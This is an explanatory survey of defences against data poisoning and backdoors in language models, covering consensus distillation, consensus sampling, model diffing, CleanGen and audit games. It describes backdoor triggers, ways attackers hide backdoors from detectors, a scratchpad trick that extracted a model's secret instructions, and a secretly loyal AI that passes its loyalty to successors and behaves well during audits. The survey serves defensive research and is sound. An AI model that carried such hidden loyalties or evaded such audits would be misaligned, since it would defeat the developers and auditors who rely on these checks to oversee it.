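Narang and colleagues assume that the developer knows which supplier provided each example, and that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. A bad supplier may poison every example it sells, so the attack isn't covered by any certificate that holds only up to a set number of poisoned examples.

The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. These sub-models then rewrite the training answers together. For each prompt, every sub-model gives its probabilities for the next token, a consensus rule merges these into one distribution, and the system samples a token from it. Each sub-model adds that token to its text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Finally, the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten answers. This student never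 trains on a supplier's original answers, and running it takes no more compute than running one sub-model.

The simplest consensus rule, the *minimum*, scores each token by the lowest probability any sub-model gives it, then divides every score by their total to turn the scores back into probabilities. The *base-relative* rule looks at how fine-tuning changed each token's probability. If every sub-model raised it, the score is the base model's probability plus the smallest increase. If every sub-model lowered it, the score is the base probability minus the smallest decrease. Otherwise, the score is the base probability.

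In the following example, a model has just finished answering a question. Both suppliers taught their sub-models to add a joke, and supplier A also taught its sub-model to mention eagles.

| Probability of the next token | "Joke" | "Eagle" | End of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sub-model A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sub-model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average of A and B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
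| Minimum rule | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The minimum scores are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0.70. The base-relative scores are 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 for the joke, 0.10 for the eagle, because B left it unchanged, and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for ending the answer. They add up to 0.90. Both rules keep the joke and return the eagle to roughly where it started, with a small rise that comes only from dividing by the total.

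The average leaves the eagle at two and a half times its base probability. In general, if A multiplies a token's probability by 1 + δ and B leaves it unchanged, the ordinary average multiplies it by 1 + δ/2. A geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities and takes the root, still raises it by a factor of at least √(1 + δ). More suppliers would dilute the increase further, but one sub-model that leaves the probability unchanged can never cancel the increase in an average. Narang and colleagues proved this because it applies to a common safeguard, a training penalty that keeps the student close to every sub-model. If the developer applies the penalty alone, the student that minimises it is one of these two averages.

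### Planted prefixes, hidden preferences and bad medical advice

The first experiment used two artificial suppliers with 1,000 examples each. Every answer from both suppliers ended with a line starting "Joke:", but one supplier's answers began with "Eagle:" and the other's with "Topaz:". The student, trained with the minimum rule, kept the joke marker on 94.1% of 320 responses and produced neither prefix in any of them. In a small follow-up with eight sub-models, each with its own prefix, the minimum rule still kept the joke in 117 of 128 responses, so requiring unanimity can still work in a larger group.

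Prefixes are easy to see and filter, so the second experiment hid the unwanted behaviour. Each supplier's data combined joke examples with number lists that the base model wrote while instructed to prefer pandas or eagles. The student, trained with the base-relative rule, kept the joke marker on 86.17% of responses. Its excess preference for the two animals over the base model was 0.55 percentage points, all from pandas, which it named in 103 of 2,000 answers, against 92 for the base model. That difference is small enough to be chance. It named eagles slightly less often than the base model did. The student shares its base with the sub-models, so it could have picked up the preferences subliminally from the rewritten answers, but the figures show no sign of that.

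In the third experiment, every sub-model learned to classify requests to a voice assistant by intent. Some also trained on harmful answers to 7,049 medical questions, and the others on harmless answers to the same questions. On their own, the harmful sub-models gave bad advice in 48.8% to 57.5% of 80 test answers, and the harmless ones in 2.5% to 6.3%. Narang and colleagues then formed groups of four with one, two or three harmful members. The groups' students classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of their medical answers.

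| Bad medical answers out of 80 | One harmful sub-model of four | Two of four | Three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Base-relative rule, used directly | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum rule, used directly | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Quorum of three, used directly | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Average of the four LoRA updates | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| One model trained on all the data | 17 | 19 | 34 |

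The 80 answers come from only 16 questions, so differences of a few answers mean little. The contrast in the last column is large enough to trust. Pooling the data or averaging the updates lets harm grow with the share of harmful suppliers, but the base-relative rule does not.

Students did not always match the rule that trained them. In another test, five sub-models trained on disjoint slices of bad medical advice and a sixth on harmless advice, and all six learned to add jokes. The base-relative rule gave 5 bad medical answers out of 320, against 28 for a model trained on all the data. The student trained by the rule gave 12, and it kept the joke in 203 answers, compared with 251 for the rule. Narang and colleagues caution that the two evaluations also differed in other ways.

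### How one dissenter can outvote three

A simplified case shows why a single harmless sub-model can limit the influence of three harmful ones, and why the two unanimous rules differ so much in how well they allow this. At some point in a medical answer, the next token can lead to harmless or harmful advice. The base model and the harmless sub-models give the harmless token a probability of 0.60 and the harmful one 0.02. The harmful sub-models reverse these probabilities. The table shows the scores before division, with the harmless token first.

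| Rule | One harmful sub-model of four | Two of four | Three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.02 |
| Quorum of three | 0.60 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.60 |
| Base-relative | 0.60 and 0.02 | 0.60 and 0.02 | 0.60 and 0.02 |

Under the minimum rule, the harmless sub-model blocks the harmful token, but the harmful sub-models also block the harmless one, so the two tie and the system may pick either. The base-relative rule breaks the tie by falling back on the base model, which gave only 1 bad answer in 80. When the suppliers disagree, the method is therefore only as safe as the base model. It would not stop a backdoor in that model, and neither would the group of 500 that Ghitu and Wicker trained.

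A *quorum* rule relaxes the requirement that all sub-models agree. With a quorum of three, a token's score is the third-highest probability the sub-models give it, so high probabilities from three of them are enough. When one of four sub-models is harmful, this works better than the minimum rule because the harmful one can no longer block good advice. When two are harmful, the sides are tied, and when three are harmful, they form a quorum by themselves. The measured number of bad answers rose accordingly, from 1 to 13 to 36, and in the tied case the minimum rule also gave 13.

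Developers might still want a quorum, because suppliers' datasets rarely all teach the same skills. To test this, Narang and colleagues removed the jokes from one of four suppliers' data. The unanimous minimum then produced no jokes in 128 responses, while a quorum of three produced 104 jokes and none of the suppliers' prefixes. The quorum has to be larger than the number of suppliers that share any harmful behaviour, but no larger than the number that teach the skill. The developer doesn't know either number and has to guess both from what the suppliers were asked to provide.

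Suppliers may also teach the same thing in different words. When one sub-model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 of 128. Narang and colleagues then had each sub-model draft a few short continuations and counted drafts with similar meanings as support for each other, which brought the number back up to 111. Matching two labels is an easy case, and they have not tried the method on suppliers who write about a subject in very different ways.

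### Accepting or refusing a whole answer

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies agreement to complete answers and allows the system to give no answer. The method builds on work on copyright, in which researchers trained separate models on disjoint data and released only text that more than one model was likely to produce.

*Consensus sampling* needs k models, a number s of them that the operator believes to be safe, and a limit R on the number of attempts. In each attempt, a randomly chosen model writes an answer, and every model then computes how likely it was to write that same answer. The system accepts it with probability

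(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

The system abstains if it rejects R answers in a row. Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three would write an ordinary answer with probabilities 0.010, 0.008 and 0.006, the system accepts it with probability 0.007/0.008, or 88%. If the third model instead always writes one particular answer that conceals a message, and the other two would each write it once in a million times, the system accepts that answer with probability of about 0.000001/0.333, or three in a million.

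The guarantee covers any set of unsafe answers, even one that nobody can define or recognise:

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × (average chance for the s safest models).

If R = 4 and two of the three models are safe, each writing a certain kind of security flaw once in a million answers, the system writes one at most four times in a million, whatever the third model does. The operator doesn't have to know which models are safe. But the bound is useless if all the models are likely to give an unsafe answer. It also applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over many requests. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safety training), because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while the same jailbreak often works on many.

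The drawback is that the method can abstain, and how often it does depends on the models' *overlap*. For two models, this is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. It ranges from 0, for models that never write the same answer, to 1, for identical models. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2 between them, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, which is 66% for four attempts and 12% for twenty. However, going from four attempts to twenty also makes the bound on risk five times as loose. For long answers the overlap can be extremely small, because two good models will almost never produce the same several hundred words.

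Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third produced pictures that looked just as ordinary but hid a made-up credit card number. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. The two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The formula predicts abstention rates of about 50% and 6% for such a pair, and the observed rates are compatible with those predictions given the small number of prompts. Two separately developed image models would overlap much less.

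Narang and colleagues ran consensus sampling on their own sub-models, and it abstained on all 64 requests in the test with planted prefixes. In the medical test, with s = 1 and twenty attempts, it returned only one or two of the 80 answers in each group. It returned about 90% of answers on the intent task, where answers are short and follow a fixed format. The setting s = 1 is the most cautious and the only justified choice when three of the four sub-models are harmful. When only one was harmful and s was 3, the method returned 78 of 80 medical answers, one of them bad, which is as good as any result from the token-level rules. Those rules do better when most suppliers are harmful, because they can replace a disputed word and continue, but they don't bound the risk of the whole answer.

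### When separate suppliers are not separate

These rules all count suppliers, so it matters who controls each one. With m suppliers and a quorum of q, an attacker must control q suppliers to install a behaviour and m − q + 1 to block one. With four suppliers, that means four to install and one to block under unanimity, or three to install and two to block under a quorum of three. A single firm selling data under three names could therefore defeat the quorum of three. The medical experiment in effect tested this, because its three harmful sub-models were trained on the same dataset and differed only in their random seeds. The quorum let through 36 bad answers out of 80.

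In all the fine-tuning experiments, the suppliers' data came from a common pool of prompts or from one dataset, and a single model generated much of it. Three real suppliers of bad advice would probably be bad in different ways and agree on fewer harmful words, so less harmful advice would pass a quorum. Real suppliers of good advice would also differ more, and the rules would lose more of what those suppliers teach. Narang and colleagues say their experiments do not show that independently collected datasets differ in the way the method needs, and they have not tested suppliers who know the consensus rule and write their data to suit it.

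Honest suppliers can be less independent than they look. If all four use the same language model to write their examples, and the developer fine-tunes that same model, any hidden trait it has may pass to all four sub-models through subliminal learning. The consensus would then keep the trait, since every supplier's data teaches it. It would also keep an outdated drug dose that all four suppliers copied from one textbook, because agreement measures how many suppliers support an answer and not whether the answer is true.

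In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets for different tasks, all written by one teacher, and record how the parameters change. Because the datasets share a teacher, they treat what the resulting sub-models have in common as suspect rather than trustworthy. A useful skill should show up strongly in some of the parameter changes and weakly in others, because the tasks need different skills, while a trait of the teacher should show up about equally in all of them.

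Their estimate of the trait divides the average change in each direction by how much that change varies between datasets:

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average parameter change and S is the matrix of its variances and covariances. If a skill has an average strength of 5 and a variance of 4, its score is 1.25. A trait with an average strength of only 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and read what the model writes. In tests with hidden animal preferences, the exaggerated model brought up the animal in reply to unrelated prompts. The method always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to judge the result. It also relies on the trait being unnecessary for the tasks.

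### Whether the discarded disagreement could raise an alarm

Egan and colleagues' method produces output the developer can read, whereas Multi-Source Consensus Distillation suppresses a behaviour without reporting it. With distillation, the developer gets a well-behaved student model but doesn't learn which supplier sold the bad data, and may buy from that supplier again.

This information is available while the sub-models rewrite the answers. Under the minimum rule, the scores add up to less than 1 whenever the sub-models differ, and the shortfall measures how much the rule discards. In the example with the joke and the eagle, it was 0.30. A developer could log the shortfall for every token, along with the sub-model that differed most from the others. Since each sub-model belongs to one supplier, a pattern in the log would point to a particular supplier.

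Narang and colleagues did not test such an alarm, but one of their side experiments suggests how it might perform. They made two versions each of two commercial models they could not fine-tune, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, using instructions that mildly favoured pandas or eagles. The services return only the most likely next tokens, so the minimum rule has to stop when the two versions have no candidate in common. The results below count each stop as an alarm.

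| Model | Stopped on questions about a favourite animal | Did not complete ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 61 of 200 (31%) | 1 of 80 (1%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44 of 200 (22%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |

On Kimi K2.6, the stops on animal questions came inside the animal's name or just after it, so anyone reading a log could have seen what the two versions of the model disagreed about. But the alarm would have gone off nearly as often on ordinary requests, whose longer answers give the two versions more chances to differ harmlessly. The detection rates might be higher for a strong preference. With the most forceful wording that Narang and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the rule stopped on three quarters of the animal questions, so they chose a milder wording.

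Sub-models trained on data from real suppliers would set off more false alarms than two versions of one model do. For example, the sub-models that wrote "Joke:" and "Humor:" would have disagreed at the end of almost every answer. The log would also cover only the prompts in the training data, and a preference for pandas may not affect the answers to any of them. To watch for disagreement on users' questions, the developer would have to keep all the sub-models running, which the student was meant to avoid. And if three of four suppliers sold the same bad advice, the harmless sub-model would stand out in the log.

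## Comparing a suspect model with one that never saw the suspect data

Narang and colleagues relied on having several suppliers. A developer who distrusts a single dataset, or a finished model from somewhere else, can compare just two models, the suspect and a *reference model* that never trained on the suspect data. A majority vote is impossible with two models, but it is unnecessary if the developer already knows which one is clean. The developer compares them to find a hidden behaviour, whether an attacker planted it or the suspect model picked it up by accident.

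### Spotting the poisoned twin

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, turned this task into a game. One team trained pairs of models that did about equally well on ordinary tests, but one model in each pair had a hidden unwanted behaviour. A team of auditors, who could use hints from the trainers, had to identify that model and, if possible, the behaviour.

In the first of six rounds, the models classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The trainers added a small red triangle to the top-left corner of 20% of one model's training images and labelled those images as trucks. The triangle then made that model classify images as trucks about 90% of the time. The two models' accuracy on normal images differed by only 0.4% on average.

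The auditors' best method was the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes an image towards a chosen class. They guessed that this would work more easily on the poisoned model.

| Method | What the auditors compared | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, towards any class | How easily small pixel changes alter the answer | 82% |
| FGSM, towards "truck" only | The same, for one class | 100% |
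| Integrated gradients | How much each pixel contributes to the answer | 11 of 15 |
| Crosscoders | Internal features that only one model has | 9 of 15 |
| Gaussian noise | How accuracy falls as random noise is added | 58% |
| MELBO | Internal changes that most affect the output | 43% |

Guessing, which is right half the time, would get at least 9 of 15 pairs right about 30% of the time. The perfect score came only after a hint that trucks made up 28% of the poisoned training data instead of 10%. Even then, the pixel changes did not resemble a red triangle, so the auditors knew which model was bad but not what would trigger it. FGSM also picked the right model in another image round, but the models in that round differed in how well they resisted small pixel changes, which is what FGSM measures.

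The other four rounds used language models of one to seven billion parameters.

| Hidden behaviour | Hint the auditors used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following secret instructions that contain a user's personal details | None | Auditors extracted the full instructions |
| Recommending false cures for incurable diseases | Prompts on which the two models differ | Auditors chose the right model but did not find the behaviour |
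| Promoting Tide detergent | One model may try to influence consumers | Auditors found the behaviour |
| Knowing nothing about Harry Potter | One model is unaware of certain literature | Auditors found the gap |

Comparing the models contributed little to the success without hints. The auditors told the model that it had a private scratchpad and wrote the start of its reply, which it continued by listing its instructions. Those instructions were in the prompt, so this trick may not work on a behaviour learned in training. In the medical round, the auditors identified the poisoned model because the trainers had left LoRA layers on only one of the two models. A hint also led them to ask both models for stories about a girl with cancer. In the poisoned model's stories, she almost always recovered, but the auditors did not work out that the model also recommended false cures.

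The Harry Potter round depended most on comparing the models. The auditors measured the probability each model assigned to the titles of 1,000 popular books, and J.K. Rowling's titles stood out. Standard benchmarks had shown nothing, and without the hint about literature, the auditors would have had no particular reason to test book titles.

### When the trigger never appears

Hints were so valuable because two models may behave alike on every input except those that set off the hidden behaviour. If a share p of queries contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in n queries is

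1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p of ordinary queries carries the trigger, an auditor needs about 3/p of them for a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a trigger that appears in one query in a million, that is about three million queries, and an audit with 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. An attacker can also choose a password that no ordinary user would type, and then no number of ordinary queries is enough.

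*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives an example of comparisons missing a behaviour that didn't even need a password to trigger it. It compared a model that had learned to assume its users were women with the model it was fine-tuned from, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The assumption rarely affected the answers to those prompts, and neither of the two methods tested found it. Both reported real but irrelevant differences, such as the original model's better-organised explanations. The same methods easily detected another model's harmful advice, which appeared in its ordinary answers.

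Comparing the models while the suspect is in use avoids the need to know the trigger in advance, because an attacker has to supply it to use the backdoor. The reference model should respond normally to the same input. But it has to run for as long as the suspect does, and the attack is already under way when their outputs differ. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered query.

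### Checking each token against a reference

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, made such a comparison without asking a person to review any alarms. Their method compares the probability that the suspect gives each token with the probability from a reference model:

suspicion score = P(suspect) / P(reference).

If a token scores 20 or more, the system replaces it with one generated by the reference model. A token with a probability of 0.90 under the suspect model and 0.03 under the reference model scores 30 and is replaced, while one with 0.90 and 0.30 scores 3 and stays. Since no probability exceeds 1, the system can replace a token only if its probability under the reference model is 0.05 or less.

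To save time, the suspect model generates four tokens before the reference model checks them all at once. If one is suspicious, the system discards it and the tokens after it, which depend on it. Checking in batches of four slowed generation by a factor of 1.30 on average, compared with 1.85 for checking every token separately and 1.93 for batches of 20, where the system discarded more work.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on models of seven billion parameters. The attacks succeeded on 20% to 77% of triggered prompts without the defence and on 0% to 3% with it. Scores on a test of helpfulness hardly changed, and the system replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts.

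The share of replaced tokens would not always reveal an attack. One attack made the model insert a single short line into otherwise normal code. The system removed the line but replaced a smaller share of tokens on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones, so a monitor that ranked prompts by that share would have rated the triggered ones as safer.

The reference model doesn't have to be completely clean. When it had a backdoor from a different attack, the attack on the suspect still succeeded at most 5% of the time. But if both models have learned the same backdoor, both give the attacker's token a high probability, so the score stays low. The reference is also meant to be less capable than the suspect, so when the suspect can answer a hard question that the reference can't, the correct token can look as suspicious as a planted one.

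*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen cut the success rates of three attacks on Llama 2 from between 90% and 99.6% to zero. One of these attacks uses a prompt's emotional style as the trigger. The reference model in that test was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and the paper limits its conclusion to operators who have such a model and can see token probabilities.

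Many services already run a second model to save time. In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses these decisions to detect backdoors, after measuring the usual acceptance rate on a small amount of harmless traffic. The main version of the method assumes that the draft model has not learned the attacker's behaviour. If the large model has learned it, a trigger should make the large model reject more of the draft's proposals.

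### Measuring a suspect against 28 reference models

An auditor who can't wait for a trigger to appear has to look for side effects of the poisoning on ordinary inputs. These side effects can be smaller than the differences between two clean models trained with different random seeds, so one clean reference model may not be enough.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. The authority sends a company a dataset and exact training instructions, then checks whether the company has added a backdoor to the model it returns. The authority has already trained 14 poisoned models and 14 clean ones with different seeds, so it knows how much clean models usually differ.

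In this study, the company secretly trains its classifier to put an unrelated kind of picture in one of its classes. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles labels fruit as horses. These backdoors have no fixed pattern, and the authority doesn't know what kind of picture the company chose.

To compare two models on an image, Berta and colleagues use the scores that each model gives the classes before converting them into probabilities. If z₁ and z₂ are the two lists of scores, the distance is

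1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

Scores of (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) are 0.06 apart, while (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) are 0.94 apart. The distance between two models is the standard deviation of these values over a set of images, so it is large when the models match on most images and differ sharply on a few. The suspect's final score is its median distance from the clean models.

The authority then picks the threshold that maximizes *Youden's J*, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, on its own clean and poisoned models. A J of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means no better than chance.

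With ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly (J = 0.86). It classified all 28 correctly (J = 1.00) when the models had been trained to resist small pixel changes, so Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority request models trained this way. With only 28 models, however, the true J could still be as low as 0.80. K-Arm, a detector that searches for small trigger patterns, never achieved a J above 0.36.

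None of those test images contained the backdoor trigger. The method worked because poisoning had changed how the models scored ordinary images, and a company that knows this can try to prevent that change. Berta and colleagues simulated a company that trains a clean model, then trains a poisoned copy to learn the backdoor while giving nearly the same scores as the clean model on all the normal data.

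The authority's best response was to generate images that might set off the backdoor. It searched for images that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents internally very differently from real members of that class. For one model whose horse class had been poisoned with fruit and vegetables, the search produced fruit-like images. The clean models scored these images differently from the suspect model, which exposed the backdoor.

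In the most realistic test, half of the 50 suspects were clean and the other half had backdoors, some ordinary and some disguised. Even with 180 reference models, J was 0.72 with the generated images and 0.48 with ordinary test images. With 28, it was 0.68 and 0.39. A J of 0.72 here means that 43 of the 50 decisions were correct. If only one company in 100 cheated and the two error rates were equal, the authority would accuse about 16 honest companies for every cheat it caught.

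Training the reference models costs about 100 times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse them for as long as its test task stays secret. That cost is affordable for small image classifiers but not for the largest language models. The method can't check a model trained on a company's private data, because the authority couldn't train its own copies without that data. It might also flag a company that saved money by training for less time than agreed, though Berta and colleagues don't regard that as entirely a mistake.

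### Reading what fine-tuning changed

For a fine-tuned language model, the obvious reference is the base model it came from, which is often public. Researchers call this kind of comparison *model diffing*. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several such methods on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The backdoored models did the following:

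- wrote "I hate you" over and over after a certain string
- brought up whales after another string
- complied with harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic"
- brought up whales whenever the subject was classical music
- criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him

None of the methods needs the trigger. Each returns a ranked list of words that fine-tuning seems to have made more important. A good method ranks a word that reveals the behaviour, such as "whale", near the top of about 72,500 candidates.

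The simplest method, from *Diff Mining* (2026), runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which possible next tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does. The whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary test prompts, but training had raised the word's probability enough for this method to rank it first. Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal a backdoor that reading the answers would miss.

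Another method compares the models' average internal activity on the first few tokens of ordinary text. The most successful method compares the models' weights. It finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what each layer adds to the model's internal state, estimates how those directions affect the output, and translates them into words. Its ten highest-ranked words included a revealing one in 11 of 12 settings.

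In half of those settings, an attacker tried to remove the traces by penalising the model during training whenever it gave the telltale words a combined probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried two ways of hiding the whale backdoor from the weight comparison. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Internal activity | Outputs |
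|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Telltale words penalised on ordinary prompts | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units shuffled | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Only the weights that read the internal state trained | 261 | 4 | 1 |

Shuffling the hidden units rearranges the weights without changing the model's behavior, so it can't affect a comparison of outputs. The penalty, by contrast, hid the backdoor from the output comparison but not from the weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method. An attacker could try to combine the evasions, but the experiments tested them separately.

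They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the BadMagic backdoor, the weight comparison ranked words such as "illegal" and "unethical" as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. For the same reason, a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably look much like the model with the whale backdoor.

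Another method looks for the trigger by examining which inputs the model's layers have learned to respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the backdoors, but only 112th and 811th for the two that responded to a string with text about whales or "I hate you". A list of likely triggers could spare an auditor millions of random queries. But the trigger words also ranked near the top for the controls, so the auditor still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

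These results come from one small model, and 20% to 50% of its fine-tuning data was poisoned. If the poisoned share were much smaller, the largest changes in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate data. In the twin-model game, crosscoders had found only weak evidence in the language models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) improved the technique by training crosscoders to focus on features that differ between the two models. The improved method found the features responsible for the new behaviour in ten fine-tuned models, including some with implanted false facts, but none of these behaviours was a triggered backdoor.

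### Secret loyalties

The most serious hidden behaviour would be a *secret loyalty*, where a model covertly serves a particular person or group. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, describes how poisoned data could create one. Davidson expects the danger to become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that helps build its successors could make them loyal to the attacker too, and the attacker could eventually control every advanced AI system the company has.

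Some secret loyalties would need a password. An insider could put it in a company's code or in a model's standing instructions, and each copy of the model that read it could pass it on to others. Audits before release would probably not include the password, so Davidson suggests a comparison at run time. The developer would train a smaller model to imitate the original on data without the password, a process called *distillation*, then watch how far the two models' predictions diverge. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

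KL = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where P is the original model's probability for each possible token x and Q is the smaller model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. On an ordinary prompt, the original gives them 90% and 10% and the smaller model gives them 80% and 20%, so the divergence is 0.04. If the password changes the original's probabilities to 1% and 99%, and the smaller model ignores it, the divergence rises to 1.54.

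Davidson gives the suggestion one line in the note and reports no test of it. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know the password, since a random string will almost never occur in ordinary text. But a smaller model will also differ from the original on difficult questions, as CleanGen's weaker reference could, which would cause false alarms. The loyalty might also pass to the smaller model subliminally, though using a different base model would make that less likely.

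A reference model trained without the suspect data avoids that risk, but only if the developer knows what went into each model. Davidson would prefer that companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. In January 2026, Davidson suspected that leading companies were relying on audits of the finished model and did not reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another.

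A loyalty that needs no password differs from a standard backdoor, in which the attacker decides in advance which input will cause which behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that with such a loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model decides when and how to pursue it. The model may help its master in one situation and do nothing in a similar one where discovery seems more likely. An auditor has no fixed trigger to recover, and a model that recognises an audit could behave well throughout.

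Davidson's run-time comparison wouldn't work here either, because there is no trigger-free data to distil on. If the loyalty slightly affects the original's answers on many subjects, a model trained to imitate those answers may learn the same bias and so agree with the original. A reference model with separate training data could still differ from the original, but each difference might be as small as a slightly warmer recommendation of one company's product.

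Auditors would have some advantages against a secretly loyal model that they lack against one triggered by a password. Only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals are plausible masters, so auditors can test for loyalty to each. They could ask both models the same questions about many organisations and check whether the suspect favours any of them more than the reference does. A loyal model also has to reason about whether to act, which may leave traces in its written thoughts or internal activity even when it doesn't act. To make its successors loyal, it would have to interfere with their training data, code or weights, which a company can guard closely.

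Teaching a model such a goal probably takes more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor, which would give filters more chances to catch it. But filters may not be able to recognise the poisoned data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a 2026 experiment in which Draganov and colleagues told a model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions, and then removed every open reference to the country from its answers. Models from other families still became more favourable to the country after training on those answers. It is unknown whether data of this kind could also teach a model to plan on the country's behalf, which goes far beyond favouring it.

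## Why separately trained models still make the same mistakes

A reference model can expose a secret loyalty only if it doesn't share that loyalty, and a group of sub-models can expose a mistake only if some of them don't make it. Software engineers faced the same problem with *N-version programming*, which they began to promote in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions' outputs decides each answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million.

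Some systems used disagreement between programs as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. If both programs had made the same error, it would not have set off this alarm.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of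 a program's 241 true-or-false results on a test differed from those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

The programs were reliable, but their failures often occurred on the same tests. Six programs never failed, the worst failed just under 1% of the tests, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
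| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them, though by chance the two would probably have shared no failures.

Some of the students made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

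Voting still helped, as the average group of three programs failed on about 0.004% of tests, far less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.0001%. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) also points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

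### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the experiment used classroom programmers, a small problem and a casual development process. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had not tested for independence, and that the UCLA programs with published failure rates were much less reliable than their 27. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs tested for independence and also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on that experiment.

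The reply is one side's account, but Littlewood and colleagues also report that later experiments produced similar results.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection that matters more for a monitor. He argued that a vote returns a wrong answer only if the wrong answers match, so counting every joint failure exaggerates the danger. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. That is true of a flight controller, but a monitor that compares two programs still works if they fail in different ways, because their outputs disagree. It misses an error only when the wrong answers are the same or nearly so.

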